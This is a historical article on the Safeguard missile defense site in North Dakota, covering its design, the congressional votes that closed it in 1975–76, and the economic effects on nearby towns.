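# The 1975–76 shutdown of the Safeguard missile defense site in North Dakota

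## What Safeguard was and why only one site was finished

Safeguard was a United States program of the late 1960s and 1970s to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads with nuclear-armed interceptor missiles. President Richard Nixon announced it in March 1969, with plans for up to twelve sites. The Army finished only one, the Stanley R. Mickelsen Safeguard Complex in northeastern North Dakota. It entered full service on 28 September 1975, and within weeks both houses of Congress had voted to close it. The United States did not decide to deploy another ballistic missile defense of its territory until 2002. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) puts the system's cost at more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

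### Missiles, warheads and retaliation

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars, computers and interceptor missiles to destroy ballistic missile warheads in flight. U.S. officials worried most about warheads on Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear weapon from one continent to another in about half an hour. By the late 1960s, engineers on both sides were learning to put several warheads on one missile. When each warhead can be aimed at a separate target, they are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs).

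Neither superpower could stop a large attack of this kind, so each relied on deterrence by retaliation, keeping enough weapons that some would survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker's society in return. In the Congressional Record (1969), one senator counted about 1,054 American ICBMs, more than 600 missiles aboard 41 submarines, and over 500 bombers. Most of the ICBMs were Minuteman missiles in underground silos, and the fear was that big, accurate Soviet missiles might one day destroy those silos before the Minutemen could be launched.

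Under this logic, defending cities weakens the other side's ability to retaliate and gives it a reason to build more missiles, while defending silos protects one's own ability to retaliate without weakening the opponent's. Safeguard's planners shifted from defending cities toward defending silos but kept nearly all the equipment.

### How an engagement was meant to go

The design came from Nike-X, a project that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara started in 1963 after refusing to deploy the Army's earlier Nike Zeus. Decoys had been a serious problem for Zeus because a light decoy in space follows the same path as a real warhead, and the two are hard to tell apart on radar. Nike-X added a second, much faster interceptor for use inside the atmosphere, along with phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many more objects than a rotating dish.

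If a Soviet warhead had come over the Arctic toward the Minuteman field around Grand Forks Air Force Base, the Perimeter Acquisition Radar would have detected it first. Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, a series by the historian of the Army's missile defense command, describes this radar as a concrete building 128 feet high with 6,888 antenna elements in one wall. It would have followed the warhead long enough to calculate its trajectory, then sent the track to the Missile Site Radar at Nekoma and to the North American air defense command in Colorado.

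The pyramid for which the complex is best known housed the Missile Site Radar and had a round antenna on each of its four faces. This radar was designed to take over tracking a warhead once it came within range. Computers in the same building would then calculate where an interceptor could meet the warhead and when to launch it.

Spartan, a three-stage missile, was the first interceptor to launch. It could reach warheads at altitudes of up to 100 miles, well above the atmosphere, and it carried a nuclear charge, so it did not need a direct hit. If Spartan failed or destroyed a decoy instead, the remaining objects would fall into the atmosphere. Drag would slow the light decoys more than the heavy warhead, so the radar could tell them apart.

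By then very little time remains, so Sprint had to be very fast. A charge threw the two-stage missile out of its underground cell, and it accelerated so hard that friction made it glow in flight, according to the online chronology *Safeguard History*. Sprint was meant to destroy the warhead inside the atmosphere, as the warhead neared its target.

If the defender waits for the atmosphere to expose the decoys, the interception happens close to the warhead's target. A battery of Sprints can therefore protect only a small area, and the defender sets off a nuclear explosion above it. A hardened silo can withstand that far better than a city can. The head of the weapons division at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons, called the defense of such hard points "a much easier problem" than defending a wide area.

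The finished complex had 30 Spartan missiles, all at the Missile Site Radar, and 70 Sprint missiles split between that site and four remote launch sites. A single radar guided all 100 missiles, a weakness critics noticed early.

The Army ran 54 system tests of Safeguard at Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, between 1970 and August 1974. According to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1975* (1978), 47 achieved their objectives, two partly succeeded and five failed. The 87 percent success rate is good for such ambitious hardware, but it doesn't measure the share of attacking warheads that Safeguard would have stopped, because each test had its own objectives. The last test, for example, consisted of the Missile Site Radar tracking the nose cone of an ICBM. Other tests did include interceptions. The Spartan missile passed its first live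 test in August 1970, and the Sprint missile failed in October and succeeded in December. The Army's historians say only that the program validated critical functions within the conditions the system was designed for. The system could not be tested against a raid by many warheads amid nuclear explosions, because the 1963 test ban prohibited such explosions in the air.

### From Sentinel to Safeguard

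Safeguard's equipment predated its mission. Through the mid-1960s, McNamara repeatedly rejected Army requests to deploy an ABM system. According to Baucom's official history, *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1989), McNamara reasoned that the Soviet Union could offset an American defense by improving its offensive forces at roughly a quarter of the defense's cost, leaving both countries with more weapons and no more security.

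President Lyndon Johnson did not want Republicans campaigning on an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election, and in June 1967 China tested its first hydrogen bomb. McNamara partly gave way. In San Francisco that September, he spent most of a long speech explaining why a defense against Soviet missiles would be futile, then announced a thin defense against China, whose future ICBMs he expected to be few and crude. He described the grounds for it as "marginal". Twenty years later, he said he would like to strike the last part of the speech from the record.

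This thin system was called Sentinel. Ten of its fifteen planned locations were major cities, and many residents did not want nuclear missiles nearby. *A “Museum of Government Folly”*, Hallsell's history for the Air Force's missile wing in Montana, recounts the protest near Chicago. Scientists there warned that a base would make the city a target and that an interceptor exploding at low altitude could destroy the place it was defending. In February 1969, weeks after Nixon took office, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird stopped the program for a review.

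The review gave Nixon four options: a thick defense of the 25 largest cities, Sentinel as it stood, Sentinel's equipment moved to the ICBM fields, or no ABM system at all. He chose the third. Under the plan he announced on 14 March 1969, four of the twelve sites would be near Minuteman fields, in Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming and Missouri. The other eight would give the country light cover against a Chinese attack or an accidental launch. *Safeguard History* mistakenly describes all twelve as ICBM sites. Work would begin in Montana and North Dakota, and the administration would review the need for the rest each year.

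Safeguard used nearly the same hardware as Sentinel. During the 1969 debate, Senator Charles Percy of Illinois listed the same components for both: Sprint and Spartan missiles, two types of radar, and the computers and their software. He said only the mission differed. Spinardi also judges the technical difference slight. A system designed to stop a few simple Chinese missiles was now meant mainly to defend against a Soviet attack.

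Safeguard's backers also disagreed about its purpose. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that month that people with "at least two fundamentally different views" had united behind the plan. Some wanted to protect only the retaliatory force, for fear of an arms race. Others saw Safeguard as a first step toward a large defense of American cities against Soviet attack, and expected to ask for more later. Laird's department cared mostly about the silos, while Nixon liked to talk about protecting people. Spinardi concludes that the real puzzle is how Safeguard won approval. The coalition could get the program through Congress, but few of its members had a strong reason to defend the one small part that was eventually built.

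### The Senate vote of 6 August 1969

Safeguard came closest to defeat in a Senate vote that later accounts tend to misreport. Its opponents had rallied around an amendment by John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, and Philip Hart, a Michigan Democrat, which would have funded research on Safeguard but barred deployment. Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, also opposed the system, but she would not vote even for research money. Her own amendment, which would have cut off all funding for Safeguard, lost 11 to 89.

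According to Time's *Nation* section, the Cooper–Hart side feared it would lose without her and persuaded her to agree to a second version, which still banned all Safeguard work, including research, but left money for any other advanced ABM system untouched. Cooper and Hart then asked their supporters to vote for it in place of their own amendment. Senators spent the next hour arguing over whether an "other" system could use Safeguard's parts, and one opponent of the amendment asked whether changing the name would be enough.

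This second Smith amendment tied, 50 to 50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew, who was presiding, voted against it. The Senate voted on the Cooper–Hart amendment immediately afterward, and it failed 49 to 51, with Smith voting against it.

Agnew's vote did not save the program, though he often gets the credit, including from Spinardi. An amendment needs a majority, so the tie had already defeated this one, as Time pointed out that same month. (Hallsell's figure of 51 to 48 matches none of the day's roll calls in the Congressional Record.) A win for Smith would not have ended Safeguard by itself either. The House still had to agree and looked much friendlier to the program, and the amendment's supporters described its effect as a delay of at least a year. In December the Senate passed the appropriation 85 to 4.

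In 1970 Nixon wanted to expand Safeguard beyond the first two sites. On 12 August an attempt to delete the money for those two, where construction had begun, failed in the Senate by 33 to 62 (Voteview, *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 482*). An attempt the same day to strike $322.2 million for additional sites failed by only 47 to 52 (Voteview, *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 483*). Evidently some senators who would not halt work in progress were willing to refuse new work.

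### The treaty, the protocol and the Montana site

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country two sites, one near its capital and one near an ICBM field, with up to 100 launchers at each, and prohibited a defense of the whole national territory. A protocol of July 1974 reduced the limit to one site per country.

The United States was building Safeguard sites at ICBM fields in Montana and North Dakota, and the treaty required it to give up one of them. The treaty still allowed a second site around Washington. Lang (2017), in the *SMDC History* article on ratification, reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the administration wanted that site. Congress and much of the public did not, and the administration quietly dropped it. Domestic politics had therefore already limited the United States to one site for two years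 when the 1974 protocol made that limit binding. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow.

Montana was the obvious site to abandon because construction there was further behind. In North Dakota, crews had brought the radar pyramid to its full height in October 1971. In Montana, the Army had split the job into phases to save money, and the first contracts covered little more than excavation and the lower floors. The secretary of defense suspended work there the day after the ABM Treaty was signed in May 1972, and the government formally ended the contracts that October.

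The nearest sizable town was Conrad, a farming community. An Army engineer had told residents that the project would double the town's population in three or four years. Thousands of workers lost their jobs. Federal agencies spent millions of dollars to steady the local economy, and Safeguard's water system came to supply almost 280 farms and households. Contractors buried most of the concrete and restored the land for more than $600,000, but they left the shell of the Perimeter Acquisition Radar, which still stands near Ledger. In 1973 one congressman hoped that somebody would turn the site into a "titanium plated museum of government folly". Hallsell cites an Army estimate of $481 million in "lost effort" for the whole Safeguard program, not just Montana.

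### The North Dakota complex enters service

Construction in North Dakota began in April 1970 under a contract worth nearly $138 million, then the largest the Army Corps of Engineers had ever awarded. The builders handed over the facilities in September 1974, and the Army dedicated them on 1 October. Limited operations started on 1 April 1975 with 28 Sprint and 8 Spartan missiles.

In August an exercise confirmed that commands could pass from the air defense headquarters in Colorado to the pyramid at Nekoma, and by the 23rd the Army had moved the nuclear warheads to the site. According to Lang, the thirtieth Spartan was installed on 17 September and the seventieth Sprint on 18 September. The unit received a satisfactory rating and its nuclear certification after an inspection that ended on the 24th. Routine operation began on 28 September, three days ahead of the date planners had set years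 before, with 450 soldiers, 170 Army civilians and 1,300 contractors.

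## How the site was closed, step by step

### The Pentagon's plan to wind the site down

The Defense Department began planning to wind down the Mickelsen complex two years before it was finished. Lang reports that in the summer of 1973, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told the Army to plan to reduce the system's operational capability during fiscal year 1977. In February 1974, Schlesinger told Congress that Safeguard would run at full capacity for only a year, and less than full time after that.

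Based on that instruction, the Army planned to run the site at full strength until at least the end of fiscal 1976 and to treat the period as a trial. When the first 36 interceptors went on alert on 1 April 1975, the Army began a Safeguard Operational Experience Program to collect data on managing the software, passing commands, keeping the warheads safe and using contractors to maintain the equipment. Meanwhile, officials considered several ways to keep the site running at a lower level after the trial.

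Lang writes that the plan called for reduced operation in fiscal 1977, while Baucom writes that the Pentagon planned to deactivate the site on 1 July 1976. These are almost certainly the same plan, because the federal fiscal year still ran from July to June in 1973, so 1 July 1976 was to be the first day of fiscal 1977. It is unclear how much of the site would have stayed running after that day. This matters because the Army could have brought a site on reduced operation back to full strength fairly quickly. Schlesinger's statement to Congress fits reduced operation better than deactivation. Either way, the Pentagon was planning on about a year of full service or less.

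### The votes of autumn 1975

Accounts of the site's completion give two dates, 28 September and 1 October 1975. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) gives 1 October as the date the complex became fully operational, "meeting to the day" an objective set four years earlier. Based on Lang's day-by-day account of the last steps, 28 September is the better date for the start of full service, and 1 October looks like the official milestone.

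Lang also says that the House Appropriations Committee recommended deactivation on the day the site reached full capability. The 28th was a Sunday, so the date may be slightly off. The House acted on Thursday, 2 October.

The House probably never voted on Safeguard separately, though many accounts say it "voted to close Safeguard" that day. No roll call on the site alone has come to light. The closure was a provision of the annual defense appropriations bill, and most likely the committee wrote it in and the House passed the bill as a whole. If so, the House majority is poor evidence of how many members wanted the site closed, because opposing the closure would have meant voting against the entire defense budget.

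During the House proceedings, members learned that the Pentagon planned to deactivate the site the following July. Baucom calls this the final nail in Safeguard's coffin. The plan can't have been a complete surprise, given what Schlesinger had told Congress in early 1974, but the firm date and the word "deactivate" may have been new.

On 3 October, Schlesinger wrote to the chairman of the Senate Appropriations Committee, asking him to keep the system running. The Army also continued planning to operate the site. On 23 October its missile defense program manager, Major General Robert Marshall, signed a plan for operating Safeguard in peace and war. The committee's report of 6 November favored operating Safeguard for a limited period and then placing it in caretaker status, with a small staff looking after the inactive site.

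The full Senate took up the question the next week. Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, who had led the opposition to Safeguard in 1969, offered an amendment on Friday, 14 November, to close the site as the House wanted. It lost narrowly. The following Tuesday he offered a compromise that let the Army keep operating and testing the long-range Perimeter Acquisition Radar but required it to shut down everything else. It passed, 52 to 47.

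In his letter, Schlesinger had stressed that the radar could add to the country's early warning of an attack. Kennedy conceded only that point in his second amendment. Only a handful of senators would have had to change their minds to turn a narrow loss into a five-vote win.

*Tuesday November 18, 1975* (1975), a digest of that day's news from the New York Times, reports that the Senate voted 95 to 2 to confirm Donald Rumsfeld as Schlesinger's successor. The Senate then passed the $90.7 billion defense bill, after refusing to cut another $564 million to match the House's total. Although the Senate had voted to close Safeguard, as a whole it did not favor cutting defense spending generally.

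The House and Senate still had to reconcile their versions in conference. According to the Historic American Engineering Record's *Phase-Out / Abandonment of the SRMSC*, a federal documentation of the site, the House version made no provision for a transition, while the Senate version allotted $19 million for one. Safeguard's supporters tried to undo Kennedy's amendment there, but the Pentagon's own deactivation plan weakened their case, and the conferees accepted Kennedy's terms. By 25 November, the New York Times was reporting that the system would shut down.

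### From the conference to the president's signature

The House approved the conference report on 12 December by 314 to 57 (Voteview, *94th Congress > House > Vote 576*). Except for the money for the long-range radar, the bill allowed the Army to spend the site's operating money only on the site's "expeditious termination and deactivation". President Gerald Ford signed the bill about two months later, on 9 February 1976.

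The cause was almost certainly Angola, where the CIA was covertly supporting factions in a civil war. Senator John Tunney of California wanted to use the same defense bill to limit American activities there to gathering intelligence. On 18 December the Senate rejected a looser substitute, 26 to 72 (Voteview, *94th Congress > Senate > Vote 605*). The next day it adopted Tunney's limit, 54 to 22 (Voteview, *94th Congress > Senate > Vote 611*). The limit changed a bill the House had already approved, so the House had to consider it again.

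The bill reached the president around 28 January, judging from a White House memorandum in the Ford Library's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 9861* (1976). The memorandum gives 9 February as the last day for action, and a president has ten days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays. Without the unrelated Angola amendment, Ford could probably have had the bill before Christmas, and Safeguard would probably have come off alert a few weeks earlier.

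Ford used all the time he had to act on the bill, but there is no sign that he was hesitating over Safeguard. The budget office advised him to approve the bill, and the Defense Department informally did the same. A veto to save this one site would have held up more than $90 billion, and the Pentagon already planned to run the site down. The bill became Public Law 94-212 when Ford signed it.

The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, calls the closure the first time Congress independently terminated a nuclear weapons program, and says that the Ford administration wanted to keep the site. The Army's historical summary gives Congress a smaller role, saying that it voted in February 1976 on the basis of an earlier recommendation by the secretary of defense to reduce operations. The summary has the month wrong, since Congress voted on Safeguard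 in the autumn and Ford signed the legislation in February, but it is right that the Pentagon acted first. The Pentagon planned to reduce operations later, however, and the administration had asked the Senate not to end them immediately. Congress brought the end forward by 142 days from the Pentagon's date of 1 July and ruled out any partial arrangement for the interceptors.

### The switch-off and the "one day" story

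The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the end of the mission on 10 February, the day after Ford signed. At 2:58 that afternoon, operators shut down the computers that ran the Missile Site Radar, and then the radar's transmitter, according to *MSR Deactivation*, a page of documents and recollections from site staff. Noel Laxdal, one of the computer operators, remembered that shutting down took more than flipping one big breaker, because the system also had rows of power supplies and air and water handlers on the floor below. He recalled the system being turned off only once before, to change the site's main power supply. Once the air handlers stopped, the building was so quiet that the staff looked around and wondered, "will they change their minds and we can turn it back on".

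The ABM Treaty allowed the United States to keep the site, although Bob Gamboa, who worked there for the contractor Western Electric, later attributed the closure to arms talks with the Soviet Union.

The Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site's *50 Years Later* (2025) counts 315 days of operation, from the first interceptors on alert to the switch-off. For the first six months, only part of the site's force was ready. All 100 interceptors were in routine service for 135 days, or 132 counting from the official completion date of 1 October. The popular story that Safeguard operated for a single day assumes that the House vote of 2 October shut it down, but the Senate had yet to act, and the site stayed on alert throughout.

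The radar and interceptors kept working until 10 February 1976, when the defense ended. Other accounts date the end of operations to November 1975, but that was when the political decision was made: the Senate voted, and newspapers reported the shutdown as settled.

### Taking the site apart

The Army first stopped the Missile Site Radar from transmitting and began removing the missiles and their nuclear warheads from the launch cells. By March, planners had divided the work into two phases. The first covered the missiles, the launch equipment, and any secret or hazardous material. The second prepared the buildings and remaining equipment for disposal and closed the base. According to the Army's historical summary, all the missiles were gone by 30 June, the end of the fiscal year. The closure eliminated 433 military and 108 civilian posts, and by August 1976 Major Fred Wegner was the only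 commissioned officer left.

Baucom writes that the site's large buildings had to stay intact until the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint US–Soviet body that oversaw the ABM Treaty, issued rules for dismantling them. He also notes another historian's claim that the commission had settled those rules by mid-1974. If that is correct, waiting for the rules can't fully explain why the pyramid is still standing. The cost of demolition is a more likely reason, because the pyramid's builders designed it to survive nearby nuclear explosions.

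Scrap-metal specialists went in to strip the pyramid around November 1977, according to *Epilogue* (2026), a history of the site's last fifty years. Wegner walked through it a last time before workers sealed the door in early 1979. He saw torch burns, loose wires and a huge hole where an elevator had been, and called the sight "almost unbelievable, like there had been an explosion". The Army later reopened the pyramid when it reconsidered missile defense, and inspectors found several feet of water on the lower levels.

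That fresh look came with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's 1980s missile defense program. The Army had given up the non-technical buildings in 1982 and took them back in 1984 in case the government decided to deploy a new system in North Dakota. But the old complex still counted as America's one permitted ABM site, and officials worried that new construction nearby might count as a second. They drew up a plan to wreck just enough of the complex to convince a "reasonable observer" that nobody could use it again. Crews would have damaged the radar faces and demolished the launch cells to a depth of more than 16 feet. The work was estimated to cost about $15.6 million in 1989 dollars, but the Army never awarded the contract. A 1991 Army study found that Safeguard's technology was too old to reuse and that its buildings would not fit the new equipment. Restarting Safeguard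 was therefore no longer practical, even though the pyramid was still standing. The site's radar and missile area now belongs to Cavalier County, which hopes to redevelop it.

Congress ended only the part of Safeguard that shot at missiles, so the Perimeter Acquisition Radar, which watched for them, never closed. The Army modified it for early warning and for assessing the size and targets of an attack, and the Air Force later took it over. Laxdal transferred there after helping to switch off the pyramid's computers, and stayed for about five years. In 2026 the radar was still in service, as Cavalier Space Force Station.

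### What the closure cost the nearby towns

Langdon, the largest town close to the pyramid, had grown quickly with the project. Employment in Cavalier County, which includes Langdon, rose 47.1 percent from 1969 to 1973, compared with 8.3 percent statewide. Sales by Langdon businesses rose about 40 percent between 1969 and 1971. According to an editorial in The Nation reproduced by the Historic American Engineering Record, 1,500 people, about a third of the town's population, had jobs connected with the ABM system by 1975.

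The first economic effects were immediate. In February 1976 unemployment reached 7.5 percent in Cavalier County and 8.6 percent in neighboring Pembina County, both above the state rate. The region also lost roughly $1.3 million in site purchases, most of it in Langdon, Walhalla and Grand Forks.

According to the Historic American Engineering Record, the population then fell by 45 percent in Langdon, 49 percent in Nekoma, 43 percent in Cavalier, 55 percent in Mountain and 23 percent in Walhalla. It does not give the years being compared. The comparison probably starts from the height of the boom, when the project had brought in thousands of workers, many of whom would have left after construction whatever Congress did. In March 1976, a Grand Forks newspaper predicted that about 1,000 people would leave Langdon and 200 would leave Nekoma. For Langdon, that would have been a heavy loss, somewhat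 more than a fifth of the population implied by The Nation's figures, but only about half the 45 percent reported later.

School enrollment in the area fell by about half, according to the Langdon superintendent. Nekoma's public school let go about half its teachers. Langdon's two new housing developments, with 300 and 200 units, were largely empty by January 1977.

Some of the lasting damage came from debt. Towns had borrowed to build utilities for a population that was now leaving. One town had put in a new water system but could not afford to hire someone to read the meters after the closure. Telephone companies had built switching centers expecting to recover the money through monthly bills. In a poll by North Dakota State University, the businesses that had overextended themselves were mostly restaurants and grocers hoping to serve military families. Many of the new utilities stayed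 solvent, though, by serving smaller communities nearby.

Residents also brought claims against the federal government, and officials processed 126 of them. The examples on record concern radar interference with televisions and garage doors, pastures spoiled by diverted water, and trucks that allegedly turned one woman's laundry yellow. These are complaints about the site's presence, so they are weaker evidence about the closure than they first appear.

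*The antiballistic missile system* (Harler, 1992), a University of North Dakota master's thesis, concludes that the "no-notice" closure harmed the local communities. The harm is clear, but the towns did have some warning. Schlesinger had told Congress in 1974 that full operation would be brief, and by October 1975 the Washington Post was reporting on a town that feared chaos if the site shut. But the towns lacked time to adjust between the final decision and the shutdown, and when they were borrowing for the boom, there was no federal plan for the bust. "We didn't ask them to come," Langdon's mayor, John MacFarlane, told a reporter. The government's Office of Economic Adjustment began working with the towns only once the closure was under way.

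Langdon and Nekoma again depended mainly on farming. Nekoma's school eventually closed for good. Nekoma's mayor said in 1981 that a town could survive losing its school as long as it had a bar, which Nekoma still had as of April 2026.

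## Why Congress closed it

### Too few interceptors

The House Appropriations Committee objected mainly on military grounds, saying the Soviet Union had "essentially nullified" Safeguard by deploying ICBMs with several warheads each. Baucom traces this argument to the Pentagon, which in September 1975 gave the committee studies showing that such missiles could overwhelm the system.

A hypothetical attack shows how quickly the site could run out of interceptors. Suppose each Soviet missile carries eight warheads and the defense fires one interceptor at each warhead. Thirteen missiles would carry 104 warheads, more than the site's 100 interceptors could engage. If the defense fires two interceptors at each warhead in case one misses, seven missiles are enough. With four warheads per missile, the totals are 26 and 13, and the Soviet Union had well over a thousand ICBMs. A real attack might have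 needed fewer missiles, because each Sprint could cover only a small area. The Sprints near one group of silos could run out while others a few miles away went unused.

Safeguard could be useful even if an attack exhausted its interceptors, because a defender of silos doesn't have to save all of them. The Grand Forks field had 150 Minuteman missiles. If the Soviet Union aimed two warheads at each silo and all 100 interceptors worked perfectly, stopping one warhead at each of 100 silos would save no missiles, because the second warhead would still destroy each silo. Stopping both warheads at each of 50 silos would save 50 missiles. The attacker couldn't tell which 50 would be defended, so it would have to send more warheads against all 150. This is a form of what Spinardi calls preferential defense. It is much less useful for cities, because a government can hardly plan to lose two-thirds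 of them.

Official estimates were less encouraging than this ideal case. A December 1969 Pentagon review of a four-site system with a total of 384 interceptors estimated that 200 to 300 Minutemen would survive an attack by 1,000 to 1,400 warheads, but that 2,000 warheads would overwhelm the defense. Weeks later, Kissinger told Nixon about an Army analysis of the first two sites alone, in North Dakota and Montana, which projected that they would save only 20 of about 1,000 Minutemen from an all-out attack. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the Pentagon counted every surviving missile and the Army counted only those that Safeguard would save. The Army's number is the better guide to the defense's value, and one site would presumably have saved fewer missiles than two sites would.

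### One radar

An attacker could defeat the site without exhausting its interceptors. Baucom describes a scenario in which relatively light warheads from SS-11 missiles destroy the site's big radars, and heavier warheads from SS-9s then destroy the silos. Nuclear explosions could also temporarily black out the radars. He reports that the House committee also took the radars' vulnerability into account.

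The Spartan and Sprint missiles were useless without the Missile Site Radar, but losing the Perimeter Acquisition Radar would have only weakened the defense. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar could detect a warhead 1,800 miles away, which left about six minutes to plan the battle. On its own, the Missile Site Radar could search out to only about 300 miles, a distance the same warhead would cover in about a minute.

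Reliance on a single radar also undermined much of the case for preferential defense. The defender could give up 100 silos to save 50, but it couldn't give up the radar, so it had to hold some Sprint interceptors in reserve to protect it. The radar pyramid's sloping concrete walls, four feet thick, would have forced an attacker to place a warhead fairly close, but they could not make up for the lack of a second radar.

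Safeguard had inherited the plan for one Missile Site Radar per site from Sentinel. One was reasonable against a handful of Chinese missiles, but a Soviet attack could include many warheads aimed at the radar itself. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, warned in January 1970 that the radars were "extremely vulnerable". The Army had wanted a second Missile Site Radar at each location but did not get it. Placed some distance from the first, it could have seen around a blacked-out patch of sky and kept the site working if the first was lost.

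By 1974 the Army was working on a replacement called Site Defense, which would use smaller radars and an improved Sprint. Baucom thinks Congress closed Safeguard because of the same limitations that had led the Army to start designing Site Defense.

### A ceiling of 100

The ABM Treaty barred the United States from making up for too few interceptors and radars by buying more. The treaty came with a five-year accord on offensive weapons that capped the number of missiles on each side but, as Lang (2017) points out in *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*, did not limit the number of warheads per missile. The Soviet Union could therefore multiply the warheads in an attack while the American defense stayed at 100 interceptors.

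The treaty's ceiling would have limited even a better system. The Army planned to build Site Defense in modules, each with three radars and about 100 missiles, and to add modules as the Soviet threat grew, but the treaty allowed only about one module.

The ABM Treaty did not require the United States to close the North Dakota site. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 to 2 in August 1972, and Congress kept funding the site for three more years. The treaty's ceiling explains why nobody could fix the site's main weakness, but not why Congress closed it when it did.

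### What the site cost

Accounts of Safeguard give very different costs, mostly because they are counting different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $906 million | The Mickelsen complex alone | Baucom |
| $5.4 billion to almost $6 billion | The whole Safeguard program | Baucom |
| About $10 billion | All the Army's missile defense work, fiscal 1956 to 1974 | Baucom |
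| Over $30 billion | The whole Safeguard program, in 2010 dollars | Spinardi |

The figure in 2010 dollars probably comes from a New York Times estimate of $25 billion in 2000 prices, which Spinardi cites in a note. People often quote the figure as the cost of the pyramid, but the complex accounts for only about a sixth of the program's cost.

Closing the site could save only its running costs and could not recover any of this money. No yearly figure for those costs has come to light, but the number of staff allows a rough estimate. About 1,920 soldiers, civilians and contractors worked there when it entered full service. At an assumed $25,000 each for pay and overhead, they would have cost about $48 million a year. Electricity and spare parts would add to that, but even twice the sum would have been only about 0.1 percent of the $90.7 billion defense bill.

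Congress saved even less if the Pentagon would have shut most of the site the following July anyway. In that case it avoided less than five months of running costs, and it kept paying for the long-range radar.

Cost mattered because the site offered little in return, so the budget alone is a poor explanation for the closure. Spinardi writes that even committed supporters of missile defense found the expense hard to justify once they doubted that Safeguard would work and knew that no more sites would follow.

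### The bargaining chip

Safeguard may also have been most useful before it was finished, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced the 1972 agreements. Baucom writes that it survived in Congress mainly as a bargaining chip to trade for limits on Soviet offensive missiles. Nixon says much the same in his memoirs. After visiting the North Dakota site in September 1972, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kenneth Rush called the system a "catalyst" for the agreements. According to Lang, he added that the Russians had been more concerned about defenses, while the Americans had wanted to talk about offensive weapons.

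The best-known quotation on the subject comes from Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser who opposed Safeguard. He recalled Nixon telling him soon after the 1969 announcement, "I need the system as a bargaining chip with the Russians." Spinardi's bibliography shows that Wiesner's son wrote the account in his father's voice and that it was published in 2003, so the quotation is weaker evidence than it looks.

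Spinardi found no conclusive evidence in Nixon's archives, but he doubts that the president meant from the start to trade Safeguard away. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a complete ban on ABM systems was "probably not in our interest". Nixon also kept pressing for the defense of the population, the part of the plan that arms controllers in Congress disliked most. He would have had little reason to risk their opposition if he needed the program only for the talks.

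Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation to the arms talks, thought Nixon became more willing to trade Safeguard after seeing how hard it was to get through Congress. The evidence fits that explanation better than a plan made in 1969 to trade it away. In 1970 the United States offered to limit each side to a defense of its capital, then offered a total ban. Either deal would have ended the North Dakota site, yet the administration was asking Congress for more sites at the time. Kissinger later called the capital-only offer a "first-class blunder". By January 1971 he was complaining that the administration was "justifying a missile defense which won't work".

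Whatever Nixon intended, the agreements were more than three years old when Congress voted to close the site. They had removed one argument for keeping Safeguard but created no pressing reason to shut it down, and the secretary of defense thought the system still had some value in bargaining.

### The case for another year

Schlesinger made three arguments for operating the site in his letter of 3 October to John McClellan of Arkansas, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Appropriations Committee. He wrote that running such a complicated system would teach the Army things it could not learn any other way. The long-range radar would improve the country's warning of an attack, and the United States should not give up its only missile defense without getting something from the Soviet Union in return. McClellan's committee agreed. It reasoned that, with almost $6 billion already spent, operating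 the site for a while before mothballing it would cost little.

The Senate could not recover the $6 billion already spent, so that spending was not in itself a reason to continue. The better version of the committee's argument is that a year of data might have been worth a year's running costs. That depended on whether the Army would build another system. This still looked possible in June 1975, when the Senate voted 54 to 39 against barring funds for Site Defense, according to Voteview's *94th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*. But when Congress ordered Safeguard closed, it also told the Army to stop work on a Site Defense prototype and limit itself to research, which left the Army with no specific system to prepare for. General Marshall, the program manager, still told Congress in March 1976 that losing the year of operation had hurt the Army's missile defense work, and he may well have been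 right about research on maintenance and training.

Schlesinger had weakened his point about Soviet concessions by telling Congress that the site would be wound down. Moscow had little reason to make concessions in return for a closure that was already planned. The Pentagon still worried about the Soviet reaction in 1976, when Deputy Secretary of Defense William Clements warned that the closure and a further cut in research money might lead the Soviet Union to lose interest in the ABM Treaty, which was due for review the next year. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

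Congress accepted only the argument about early warning, and it could act on that without keeping a single interceptor.

Outside Congress, some conservatives wanted to expand the system. One activist argued that if Soviet missiles could overwhelm one site, the United States should build twenty. The activist accepted the House committee's view of the threat but rejected the treaty, which the Senate had approved almost unanimously. At the North Dakota site's price, twenty sites would have cost about $18 billion, and the Soviet Union could have matched their 2,000 interceptors one for one with 250 missiles carrying eight warheads each.

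### What had changed since 1969

Baucom calls the New York Times report on the closure an "I-told-you-so" because Safeguard's opponents had made the House committee's basic argument six years earlier. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine told the Senate that it would gladly follow the president if the need were clear and Safeguard could be relied on to protect the Minuteman missiles (Congressional Record, 1969). But he thought the reality was much more complicated than the administration's assurances suggested.

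The administration had private doubts too. In March 1969, Kissinger told Nixon they could claim only that Safeguard would work against a "very limited" Soviet attack on the Minutemen. A year later he reported that the main contractor, Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted to leave the missile defense business. *Contractor Doubts about Safeguard* (Kissinger, 1970) explained that the White House had assumed Bell was tired of the controversy and of what had become management work, but that Bell now seemed to doubt the system itself. Bell's people expected Safeguard to meet its technical specifications but contribute very little to its military missions.

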